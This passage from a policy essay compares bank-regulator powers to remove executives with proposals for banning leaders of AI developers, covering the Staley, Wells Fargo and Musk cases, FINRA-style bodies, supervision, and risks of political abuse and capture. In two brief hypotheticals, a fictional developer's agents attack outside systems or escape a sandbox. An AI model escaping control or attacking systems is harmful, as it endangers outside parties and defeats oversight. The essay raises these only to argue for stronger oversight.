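The effect test protects the bank and its depositors. It needs the most rewriting, because an AI developer can profit from a dangerous release while people outside the company bear the risk. The culpability test would transfer well. "Wilful" disregard means going ahead despite knowing of abnormal risks, and "continuing" disregard means doing so repeatedly or over time when the risks are obvious. The FDIC compares the standard to recklessness, which is harder to prove than a failure to take reasonable steps, the British test.

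The accused can demand a hearing before an administrative law judge, where the agency must show that its case is more likely than not true. The judge recommends a decision, and the head of the agency decides. An order issued after a contested hearing generally takes effect 30 days later, which gives the person time to ask a court to block it. A federal appeals court can review the order. In extreme cases, such as an immediate threat to the bank, the agency can suspend someone before the hearing. That person can quickly ask a federal court to lift the suspension.

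When a bank's capital falls dangerously low, American agencies can also order it to dismiss directors or senior officers who were in office before the trouble started, without proving misconduct. The FDIC's *Comparison of Prompt Corrective Actions and Section 8 Actions* (2022) notes that removal orders have to meet stricter standards than these dismissals. A dismissed officer can work at another bank, so dismissal is less of a punishment than removal. An AI law could let regulators order similar dismissals when a developer's safeguards fail badly, before establishing who was to blame.

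### Who the regulators ban

The FCA banned 21 people in the year to March 2026 and 30 the year before, according to its *Enforcement data*. These figures cover the whole financial industry and include partial bans. Many recent bans followed a criminal conviction or a court judgment, and a lawyer quoted by the compliance news site GRIP said the FCA would "almost piggyback" on the courts. Over those two years, the FCA never used its power to change a senior manager's approval without the manager's agreement.

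Jes Staley was the first current or former chief executive of one of Britain's four biggest banks whom the FCA sought to ban, according to 4 Stone Buildings' *Staley v FCA* (2025).

*The Banker Removal Power* (Lin and Menand, 2022) collected the Federal Reserve's removal orders from 1989 to 2019. The Fed issued an average of 7.2 a year, and 91 per cent of them banned people who no longer worked at a bank. The Fed had never removed a senior executive of a major American bank. In a more typical case, it banned Roslyn Terry, a bank teller, for life after her employer fired her for stealing $21,200.

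Between 1989 and 1993, more than three-quarters of the Fed's domestic orders targeted presidents, chief executives, chairs and directors. As banks merged and grew, the Fed shifted its focus to junior staff. Only three of its orders addressed poor oversight or reckless management, and two of those concerned supervisors of the same rogue trader. The other 187 people had taken part in the wrongdoing themselves. A regulator would face the same difficulty with a large AI developer, because a chief executive rarely runs the tests that go wrong.

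Lin and Menand think regulators should use the power against top executives again. Written rules can't anticipate every unsafe practice, and shareholders often gain from a bank's risks. An executive who might lose the job has more reason to listen when a supervisor objects. But Lin and Menand studied only the Fed. Two other federal agencies can remove bankers, and one of them later banned the former head of Wells Fargo.

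### Staley, Stumpf and Tolstedt

In 2019 the FCA asked Barclays about Staley's relationship with Jeffrey Epstein, the convicted sex offender. Barclays replied on 8 October, in a letter Staley approved, that the two men had not been close and that their contact had ended well before Staley joined the bank. But Staley had called Epstein one of his "deepest" and "most cherished" friends in emails, and they were in touch in the days before Barclays announced his appointment, according to the FCA's *Upper Tribunal upholds Jes Staley ban* (2025).

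Staley left Barclays in November 2021 after seeing the regulators' preliminary conclusions. The FCA issued its decision notice in May 2023, and he took the case to the tribunal. In June 2025 the tribunal found that he had acted recklessly and upheld the ban from senior roles. It cut his fine from £1.8 million to £1.1 million because Barclays had since withheld deferred shares from him. Fountain Court Chambers' *Landmark decision on integrity in financial services cases* (2025) quotes the ruling, in which the tribunal called integrity, openness with the regulator and good judgement "fundamental requirements of senior managers".

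The FCA had to show that Staley had misled it, not that he had run Barclays badly, and it had hundreds of emails as evidence. An AI regulator would also find it much easier to ban a leader for a false answer than for a poor judgement about a new model.

At Wells Fargo, staff under pressure to meet sales targets opened millions of accounts customers had not asked for. The OCC (2020), which supervises US national banks, dated the misconduct from 2002 to October 2016. John Stumpf, the chief executive, retired that month. In January 2020 he agreed to a lifetime ban and a $17.5 million penalty. He had already given up or returned about $70 million in pay, four times the penalty, according to RegReport's *Former Wells Fargo CEO, others face a combined $58.5 million in fines* (2020).

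Carrie Tolstedt ran the Wells Fargo division where employees opened accounts without customers' consent. In 2020, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) sought to ban her from banking and fine her $25 million, JD Supra reports. She settled in March 2023, accepting a ban and a $17 million penalty, and also pleaded guilty to obstructing a bank examination. Claudia Russ Anderson, the division's risk officer, fought the charges, and the OCC did not ban her until January 2025.

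| Executive | Misconduct ended | Left the post | Ban became final | Time from misconduct to ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jes Staley, Barclays | October 2019 | November 2021 | July 2025 | 5.8 years |
| John Stumpf, Wells Fargo | October 2016 | October 2016 | January 2020 | 3.3 years |
| Carrie Tolstedt, Wells Fargo | October 2016 at the latest | 2016 | March 2023 | At least 6.4 years |

The average is about five years, and it would be far longer if we counted Wells Fargo from 2002. When Staley approved the letter, OpenAI had not yet released the full version of GPT-2, a model that could write a few plausible paragraphs before becoming incoherent. Days before his ban took effect, OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced that their models had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. If a case against an OpenAI executive took as long as Staley's, an executive who ignored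 the first signs of trouble in May 2026, about seven weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, would receive a final ban in early 2032.

Abolishing appeals would not solve this. The tribunal stage took just over two of the 5.8 years in Staley's case, so the FCA would still have needed more than three and a half years without it. An AI regulator would have to rely on interim measures while the full case proceeded. Within a day, for instance, it could remove a chief executive's authority to release models, and an independent panel could review that decision within a month.

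Regulators can also remove a chief executive quickly without using any formal power. Bob Diamond resigned as chief executive of Barclays in the summer of 2012, six days after the bank paid record fines for manipulating Libor. The governor of the Bank of England had told Barclays' chair that Diamond no longer had the regulators' support. Diamond had no hearing and no decision he could appeal. The method also depends on the board being free to act on the message, which a founder with most of the votes can prevent.

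### Elon Musk keeps his job

On 7 August 2018 Elon Musk tweeted that he was considering taking Tesla private and had "funding secured". The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, sued him for misleading investors and asked a court to bar him from running any listed company. They settled two days after the SEC sued. Musk stepped down as chairman for at least three years, and he and Tesla paid $20 million each. Tesla also had to add two independent directors and oversee his public statements about the company.

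The matter took only 53 days, partly because Musk gave up little. He remained chief executive and the largest shareholder, with about a fifth of the company. Within months, the SEC returned to court over another tweet.

Tesla's shares fell about 14 per cent the day after the SEC sued and rose about 17 per cent after the settlement. Investors evidently thought Tesla would be worth much less without Musk. A regulator that insisted on removing him would have hurt the shareholders it was supposed to protect. An AI regulator would protect the wider public, so a falling share price should matter less to it, but it would face the same pressure from investors and their representatives in government.

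### Credit Suisse and the power FINMA held back

In the decade or so before Credit Suisse collapsed, the Swiss regulator, FINMA, completed 11 enforcement proceedings against the bank and three against individuals. On 28 February 2023, it ordered the bank to record the responsibilities of about 600 senior employees. Less than three weeks later, the bank was failing, and the government arranged its sale to UBS over a weekend.

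Rosenbacke and colleagues note that FINMA had broad powers and used many of them, but never the strongest. They conclude that a regulator must use the powers it has. In their account of bank supervision, supervisors can take measures ranging from sending a letter to revoking a licence, and they use the milder ones a thousand times for every licence they revoke.

Removing its leaders might not have saved Credit Suisse. The bank had three chief executives and three chairs between the start of 2020 and its collapse, and the losses and scandals continued. A regulator that removes a leader also has to check that the successor fixes the original problem.

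FINMA can ban a person responsible for a serious breach for up to five years, but first it has to establish who was responsible. After the collapse it asked for a senior managers regime and the power to fine banks. In June 2025 the Swiss government announced plans for both, along with stronger powers to intervene early. The regime would make it easier to identify the person responsible, but FINMA would still have to decide to act. Legislators could make it harder for an AI regulator to hesitate by requiring it to explain publicly why a developer's leaders remain in place whenever the developer breaches the same safety duty twice.

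### What a banned founder keeps

The founder of Pellworth, the fictional AI developer, holds 60 per cent of the votes but no executive post. A British prohibition order would stop him from taking a senior job. He could still choose the board that appoints the chief executive, collect the profits and call the head of research, who has worked for him for ten years. Many staff might follow his instructions out of loyalty.

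American removal orders already address part of this problem. Someone under a section 8(e) order may not vote for a bank's directors. Mortgage Professional America's *Former Wells Fargo CEO banned from banking, fined $17.5 million* reports that Stumpf's ban covered voting as well as employment. According to the FDIC's manual, a banned majority shareholder needs permission to vote on a merger.

Britain handles votes separately, through its rules on controllers. Under the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*, a regulator can object to an existing controller if it reasonably believes there are grounds to, and it must consider whether the controller's influence is likely to harm the firm's sound and prudent management. Once it has sent a warning notice, it can suspend the controller's votes immediately, block share sales and stop dividends. The controller can go to the tribunal, but the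 votes stay suspended unless the regulator or the tribunal lifts the restriction. Suspending votes is much faster than a ban, and it would be the most useful power for an AI law to copy.

Suspending votes also gives other shareholders more power. With the founder's 60 per cent suspended at Pellworth, anyone with more than 20 per cent of the original votes would control the company. That shareholder might be a cloud computing supplier that wants larger training runs and faster releases. The regulator would have to test the new controller too, or let an independent trustee cast the founder's votes until the case ended.

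If the regulator's objection becomes final, a British court can order the sale of the shares, and the money goes to the owner. Selling a majority of a frontier developer would be difficult, because few buyers could afford it and some of those would be competitors or foreign governments. A gentler alternative would be to convert a founder's special shares into ordinary ones with a single vote each, so that the founder keeps the wealth but loses most of the control. At Meta, for example, this would end Mark Zuckerberg's voting majority. American founders would challenge either measure in court as a taking of their property.

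The casino industry offers a rare example of a founder losing both his job and his stake. Steve Wynn resigned as chair and chief executive of Wynn Resorts in February 2018, after employees accused him of sexual misconduct, which he denied. By late March he had sold all his shares, for about $2.1 billion, while Massachusetts regulators were still investigating. The company could have lost a casino licence if the regulators had found its leaders unsuitable. But Wynn owned only about 12 per cent of the company, and a board would find it much harder to push out a founder with a majority stake.

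Informal influence is harder to regulate. The American ban on taking part in a bank's affairs "in any manner" is broad enough to cover private advice. Besides requiring Pellworth's executives to record a controller's instructions, an AI law could make it an offence for them to follow instructions from a banned founder. The founder should remain free to criticise the company in public, because that is ordinary speech. The ban would also have to cover other frontier developers, including any he starts. A new company might be too small for the law to cover at first, so the ban should apply from the day the company begins planning a large training run.

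Someone also has to run the company after an executive is removed. EU law lets supervisors remove the senior management of a bank in serious trouble and, if that is not enough, appoint a temporary administrator, normally for up to a year. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, the FDIC installed Tim Mayopoulos, a former head of the mortgage company Fannie Mae, within days. It could find an experienced outsider because many people have run large financial companies, but very few have run a frontier AI developer, and most of those work for a competitor. Pellworth should have to name a deputy for each of its seven decisions in advance, and the regulator should approve at least the chief executive's deputy before any emergency.

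### When removal does more harm

Removing a leader during an emergency could make it worse. If Pellworth's agents were attacking outside systems, engineers would need quick decisions from someone they knew, and the chief executive might understand the company's computers better than any replacement. The regulator should first order the company to stop the agents, and should deal with the chief executive afterwards unless the chief executive refuses to stop them. In that case, the approved deputy should take over the decision about the agents, and nothing else should change.

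Staff may also leave with a popular founder. Most of OpenAI's employees threatened to do so in 2023, until the company took Sam Altman back. Staff would find it harder to reverse a regulator's ban this way if it covered every frontier developer in the country, because the founder could not lead them at a competitor. They could still join one without him. If Pellworth's head of security and her team all left in the same week, the company's model weights would be less safe than before the ban. The regulator could reduce this risk by letting the founder keep his money and by explaining the decision to the staff in detail. It could not eliminate the risk, so it should have a plan for protecting the weights before it acts.

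A successor who passes the fitness test might still be less cautious than the founder, or too weak to resist investors. Before acting against Pellworth's founder, the regulator should find out who would control the board without him and what they want to do with the next model. If they would be worse than the present leadership, strict conditions on the founder may be safer than a ban. However, this reasoning can easily become an excuse for not acting, and it would make a founder who surrounds himself with weak or reckless deputies the hardest to remove.

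Because of these risks, a regulator may never use its strongest power, and a founder who expects this has little to fear from it. The Fed's long record of leaving senior bankers in place makes that expectation reasonable. Smaller sanctions can deter more if the regulator uses them. A sanction a tenth as severe as a ban but 20 times as likely has twice the expected severity. Taking away Pellworth's release decision for a month might be such a sanction. It would delay a valuable product without driving out the staff or forcing a sale, and the regulator could reverse it the same day if it proved wrong.

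The regulator would then be banning a leader who had already lost some authority and continued to ignore the rules. By that point it would have a record of written warnings and broken conditions, and a deputy would already have done part of the leader's job. The ban would also be easier to defend against the charge that the government was using it to get rid of a political opponent.

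## Who should hold these powers and how to prevent their abuse

A body that can refuse, suspend and ban the leaders of AI companies needs to know those companies well without coming under the control of politicians or the industry, and it is hard to do both. Most American proposals of 2026 concern who should test models and barely address who should judge leaders.

### Four candidates

Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants a new federal agency that could, from its first day, block a model's release. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* compares it to the Federal Aviation Administration. Congress could design such an agency for the job and give it power over people as well as models. But that would require a new law, and Thomas thinks the agency could take years to set up.

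An existing department could start sooner than a new one. OpenAI's blueprint of June 2026 would strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's model-testing centre, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026). Thomas would also build on CAISI. He rates the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) lower because it lacks the technical staff and security clearances to test models for cyber or biological threats. But the SEC might be better suited to judging people, because it has decades of experience proving that executives misled somebody, which CAISI has never had to do.

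A self-regulatory organisation like FINRA, which oversees American brokers, could pay staff more and write rules faster than an ordinary government agency. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs roughly $1 million a year, which is more than Congress lets ordinary agencies pay.

Britain and the EU have the most practice at testing executives, through the PRA, the FCA and the European Central Bank. Britain's AI Security Institute also employs experienced model evaluators, though it cannot regulate anyone. But most of the executives Britain and the EU would need to judge work in California.

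### How FINRA registers and bars people

Thomas (2026) explains in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* that every brokerage firm and registered representative must belong to FINRA, a private body supervised by the SEC, to trade securities. Someone FINRA bars therefore can't simply move to another broker. Industry fees fund FINRA's $1.3 billion budget, which is almost as large as the SEC's.

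To register a new broker, a firm files a form covering the person's past jobs, criminal record, customer complaints and regulatory penalties. The broker also gives fingerprints and passes exams. Some events, such as a felony conviction in the past ten years, disqualify a person automatically, although a firm can ask permission to employ them anyway. When a broker leaves, the firm has 30 days to file a second form giving the reason. The public can look up much of the record online. These checks cover a person's history and knowledge, but they test judgement less than the PRA's interviews with would-be chief executives do.

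To bar a broker, FINRA's enforcement staff file a complaint, and a panel decides the case. The panel normally consists of a professional hearing officer and two people from the industry. The broker can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, then to a federal court, and the bar stays in force during the appeal to the SEC. FINRA can also bar people for refusing to answer its questions. Thomas notes that the people it questions have no protection like the Fifth Amendment's against self-incrimination. A duty to answer would be very useful to an AI regulator investigating a founder who gives instructions by telephone, but the law should stop prosecutors from using the compelled answers in a criminal trial.

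Morgan (2026), in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, argues that FINRA itself is unconstitutional. The courts have not gone that far, but in 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a firm, Alpine Securities, before the SEC could review the decision. A private body that banned an AI executive with immediate effect might face the same problem, so a government agency would probably have to confirm the ban before it took effect.

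### What the FINRA-style plans leave out

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an industry-funded standards body under federal oversight. At first, developers would voluntarily submit models up to 30 days before release. Later, they would have to pass the body's tests to sell their models in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown. Hassabis wanted it working "before year-end", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

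The essay mentions individuals only briefly, listing "vetting key personnel" among good practices for developers. The phrase directly follows cybersecurity in the list, so it probably means screening staff for spies and saboteurs. In any case, the company would do the vetting, and Hassabis proposes no penalty for executives.

Days later, news emerged of a plan that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. It would create a new regulator reporting to the SEC, but its funding, its tests and the SEC's exact role were unclear, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). By September, a draft executive order had failed to win enough support within the administration. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic then decided to go ahead with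 a standards body without government oversight. OpenAI had publicly confirmed that the three were working on one, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

| Plan | Government oversight | Power over companies | Power over individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's standards body | Federal | Model reviews, voluntary at first | None; companies vet their own key staff |
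| Treasury plan, as reported | SEC | Safety vetting of models; details undecided | None reported |
| Thomas's design | A supervisor built from CAISI | Binding rules, tests, fines and suspension of models | Possible licences for safety officers |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | None | Standards for tests, incident reports and auditors; enforcement undecided | None reported |

All four plans borrow from FINRA, but none includes its power to bar a senior executive from the industry. Thomas's earlier article proposes letting the AI body shut down a developer in an extreme case. A regulator would hesitate to close a company with millions of customers, but might find it easier to ban the one person who caused the problem.

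### Supervision has to come first

Suppose a regulator could ban the chief executive of Pellworth, the fictional developer, but saw only what Pellworth published. It would act on scandals reported in newspapers and miss the unanswered warning in an internal message. British bank regulators can ask which executive will fix a problem because their supervisors have already found it.

Peter Wills (2025), in *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, argues for supervising AI companies in a similar way. Supervisors would have broad rights to information and wide discretion over what to examine and how to respond, and they could prohibit, delay, modify or undo a model's deployment. In 2014 the Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 people to each of the eight largest American bank holding companies. At that ratio, six AI developers would need 90 to 120 supervisors. Even at $1 million per supervisor,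 this would cost less than a tenth of FINRA's budget.

The law also has to apply to the company rather than to particular models, because a law about models would miss dangerous conduct that has nothing to do with a model's properties. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives three examples: a developer might guard a powerful algorithm badly, fail to screen staff who could sabotage its systems, or quietly abolish an internal check on such risks. An executive could answer for each of these.

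Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest covering any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on frontier research. Thomas would cover anyone with a model trained using at least 10^26 calculations, though he expects to replace that measure. Spending is the better trigger for rules about people, because a chief executive should not move in and out of the regime when engineers find a way to train models with less computation. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that OpenAI's small o1-mini model outperformed many larger ones at coding while probably falling below the 10^26 line.

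The closest thing to supervision so far is voluntary. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six staff of the evaluator METR would have access similar to an employee's, and compared them to examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which test or study AI models. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

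These evaluators can look inside the companies and warn the public, but they cannot order either company to stop a test, postpone a release or remove anyone. Before OpenAI announced its agreements, Rosenbacke and colleagues listed three things that bank supervisors have and Anthropic's evaluators would lack: pay that doesn't depend on the bank, a known series of steps from a question to an order, and the power to act at the end of those steps. They propose giving evaluators a contractual power to stop large training runs, releases of the most capable models and the use of agents outside a sandbox.

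The latest White House commitments don't fill the gap. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that six companies agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee by the end of January. The pledges are voluntary and set no date for the audits themselves.

A law could let evaluators already working inside AI companies send the regulator an unredacted copy of any report, and require the responsible executive to answer it in writing within a week. The evaluators would still have no power to punish anyone, but the executive could no longer claim to have missed the warning.

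### A government that chooses AI's leaders

The most serious objection to a removal power is that a government might use it to take control of the industry. If a president could get a chief executive banned, the board would know why and would pick a successor the White House liked. If this happened at four or five companies, people loyal to the president would control the country's most capable models, and the president could use those models for surveillance, propaganda or war.

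The case of Jack Ma, the Chinese founder of Alibaba, shows why such abuse is hard to police. In October 2020 Ma publicly criticised China's financial regulators. Ten days later they halted the stock market flotation of Ant Group, the payments company he controlled, and in 2023 he gave up control of it. Regulators had good reason to worry about Ant, which arranged huge volumes of consumer loans while bearing little of the risk, but they may also have wanted to punish a critic. Outsiders can't tell how much each motive mattered, and they would often face the same problem in a case against the head of an AI company.

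American law protects independent agencies from political control less than it used to. For decades, Congress allowed presidents to dismiss these agencies' commissioners only for reasons such as neglect of duty. *Trump v. Slaughter* arose when President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission, without any such reason. Thomas writes that the president can remove the leaders of independent agencies at will since the Supreme Court's ruling. He concludes that any supervising agency will be subject to political control, so a new one would be no safer than the Commerce Department.

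In June 2026 the US government showed how quickly it could act against one developer. The Commerce Department used export controls to block foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's best models, and Anthropic temporarily disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The controls lasted from 12 June to 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). The government also persuaded OpenAI to change the plans for its next release.

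Officials imposed the restrictions because the cyberattack abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed them and business leaders. Claims Journal reports that officials had identified safety problems. Both companies called the response excessive. Thomas says informal negotiations ended the restrictions.

In this episode, the government acted against models for a plausible security reason and relented within three weeks, which does not show it trying to choose a company's leaders. But it gave its reasons only in outline, and Anthropic had to bargain with the officials who had imposed the restriction. If those officials could also have opened a fitness case against Amodei, he would have had a personal reason to give them what they wanted.

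Supporters of a removal power can reply that governments already have leverage over AI companies through export controls, public contracts and antitrust cases, and that a fitness law would at least set out grounds for removal and give the executive a hearing. That is true, but an antitrust case, unlike removal, leaves the chief executive in office to fight it.

### Testing the safeguards

If the White House wanted Pellworth's chief executive removed because she had refused to let the armed forces use a model, five common safeguards would protect her to different degrees.

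Statutory grounds help a little. Refusing a government contract would not be one of them, but officials would have reason to look for a pretext among the others, and nearly every developer will have missed a test or sent a report late. Federal Reserve governors can be removed only for cause, yet in August 2025 President Trump tried to dismiss one of them, Lisa Cook, over allegations about her mortgage applications. She denied the allegations. The regulator should also have to show how it treated the same breach at other developers.

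Britain separates the people who investigate an executive from those who decide the case. This protects the executive only if no politician can dismiss both. In the United States, the safest arrangement is probably for the agency to investigate and for a federal judge, who has life tenure, to decide whether to ban the executive. The SEC already asks courts to bar people from serving as company directors, as it did in its case against Elon Musk. Courts are slow, so the agency would need temporary power over model releases while a case is pending, and any use of that power would need its own quick review.

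Fixed terms no longer protect the head of an American agency from dismissal, but they still work elsewhere. Members of the European Central Bank's executive board serve a single term of eight years, and only the EU's Court of Justice can remove them early. Thomas tries to recover this protection by giving his self-regulatory organisation a board whose members serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board can dismiss them.

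That might not survive a lawsuit. In 2010 the Supreme Court struck down limits on dismissing members of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a nominally private body that oversees auditors. The SEC appointed its members, and both sides agreed that the board was part of the government for constitutional purposes. The more say the government has in choosing Thomas's board, the more that board will resemble the accounting board.

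Published reasons would make a pretext harder to maintain, because journalists and rival companies could check them. The government has not set a good example. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the rules for federal model reviews are secret and that mainly large companies have read them. Some evidence in a fitness case will be secret for good reasons. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest letting officials classify a record's contents but never its existence, which would be a sensible minimum here.

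A fast appeal matters most, because a company under pressure may settle before a judge hears the case. The export controls on Anthropic lasted 19 days. If an appeal took six months, Pellworth's board would be left to negotiate, and it might offer to remove the chief executive. She should be able to get a hearing within three days, and the ban should not take effect before the ruling unless the agency can show an immediate danger. Lisa Cook stayed at the Federal Reserve while she challenged her dismissal because the courts acted quickly.

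The law should also provide that the deputy whom the regulator approved in advance takes over until the board chooses a permanent replacement. Officials could object only on the grounds that apply to everyone.

Together these measures would probably defeat a clumsy attempt to remove a critic. They would not stop a private conversation with Pellworth's chair, like the one that ended Bob Diamond's career at Barclays, and they would not help where a government ignores its courts. A country with such a government should not create a removal power at all. It could still require named responsibilities and written answers to warnings, which give politicians much less power to misuse.

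### Capture by the industry

Taking these powers away from the president tends to give the companies more influence over them. FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry, and Thomas wants a similar public majority on an AI body's board. But FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, whereas an AI body might have a dozen, each with a lot of money and political influence.

Thomas expects member companies to enforce the rules against one another, since each wants its rivals examined. That seems plausible for model tests but less so for cases against individuals, because a dozen chief executives might all prefer a body that never bans any of them. If Pellworth's rivals judged its leader, they might instead vote to remove her because she was good at her job. Industry governors should therefore help write the technical rules but take no part in cases about individuals.

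Finance offers a warning against leaving oversight entirely to an industry body's members. According to the Cato Institute, gaps in self-regulation led Congress to expand the SEC's authority over self-regulatory organisations in 1975, and the SEC also influenced them through informal pressure. A private AI body might also become more governmental over time, which would reduce the risk of capture but bring back the political risk. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*, accepts such bodies as only one part of AI regulation.

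Grounds for a ban do not help if the regulator can ignore them, so the law has to require the regulator to open a case after certain breaches. Separate investigators are useful because supervisors who spend years inside a company may come to share its views. Wills suggests moving supervisors between institutions at least every five years and making them wait several years before working for a company they supervised. Both rules would be hard to apply in a field with so few experts, and the second would deter good applicants unless the pay made up for it.

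Fast appeals don't address regulatory capture. An executive who is banned will appeal, but when a friendly regulator drops a case, neither the regulator nor the executive will object. Rosenbacke and colleagues want supervisors to record their decisions not to act, and want someone to review those decisions. An AI law could go further and let a whistleblower or a state attorney general request the review.

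A developer could also capture the oversight body by controlling its funding. Thomas would fund the body through a charge on companies that provide computing power, so that no developer could threaten its budget. Rosenbacke and colleagues prefer a pooled fund run by an independent body. Either is better than funding oversight through a contract that the developer can cancel.

### A chief executive in California

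A British regulator that banned Pellworth's chief executive could keep her out of the London subsidiary but could not make the board in California dismiss her. American courts also generally refuse to enforce other countries' fines. The EU's AI Act requires foreign developers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative in the EU, but that person has no more control over training than the manager of the London subsidiary does.

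Market access gives more leverage. Britain could let Pellworth sell its models to British customers only if the people who control training and release had passed a fitness test. If Pellworth's leader failed, the company would have to choose between that leader and the British market. If Britain brought in 4 per cent of its revenue and the EU 20 per cent, Pellworth might well give up the British market to keep a famous founder, but it would be much less willing to give up the EU market.

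The threat also has two weaknesses. British hospitals and businesses would lose a service they relied on, so ministers might back down first. And Pellworth could stop selling in Britain but keep training and using dangerous models in California, where an agent could escape and still attack British computers.

*International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* (Caputo, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a British law should apply to companies whose systems could have "substantial and foreseeable harmful effects" on the country. This would give Britain a legal claim over Pellworth even if it sold nothing in Britain, but not a way to enforce that claim. Under the proposal, Britain would rely on credible assurances from foreign regulators where possible and keep direct powers for emergencies. No American regulator assesses AI executives yet, so Britain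 could not rely on one for fitness tests.

They also describe a "London Effect", in which British rules influence companies abroad. This could work better for records than for bans, because a company can offer different models in different countries but has only one chief executive. If Britain required a statement of what the chief executive is accountable for, American investors, prosecutors and journalists could read it too once it was public. A British regime would bind Hassabis, whose company is based in London, more tightly than his American rivals, and he might reasonably complain.

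### What the regulator should publish

Outsiders need figures that could reveal either political misuse or excessive leniency.

| What to publish | What it could reveal | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates refused, approved on conditions, or withdrawn after a concern | Whether the fitness test stops anyone | Companies may stop nominating unusual candidates |
| Interventions at each developer, from warnings to bans | Whether the regulator uses its milder powers and treats companies alike | An honest developer may report more and so receive more warnings |
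| Company decisions changed after a challenge | Whether objections have any effect | Staff may raise trivial objections to increase the total |
| Median and longest time from first warning to final decision | Whether cases end while they still matter | The regulator may choose easy cases |
| Appeals, including those the regulator lost | Whether its evidence is sound | A perfect record may mean that it avoids difficult cases |
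| Breaches on which it took no action, with reasons | Leniency towards powerful companies | Standard wording may hide the real reason |
| Contacts from politicians or rival companies about a named executive | Attempts to influence a case | People may avoid official channels |

None of these figures shows whether executives have become more careful. To measure that, the regulator should count the required tests that developers skipped and the written safety warnings that went unanswered for more than 30 days. It should start counting a year before the law takes effect, so that it can rely less on opinion surveys than the PRA did. Half a dozen AI companies are too few for a proper statistical test, but a fall from 40 unanswered warnings to five would still be useful to know about, unless staff had simply stopped writing warnings.
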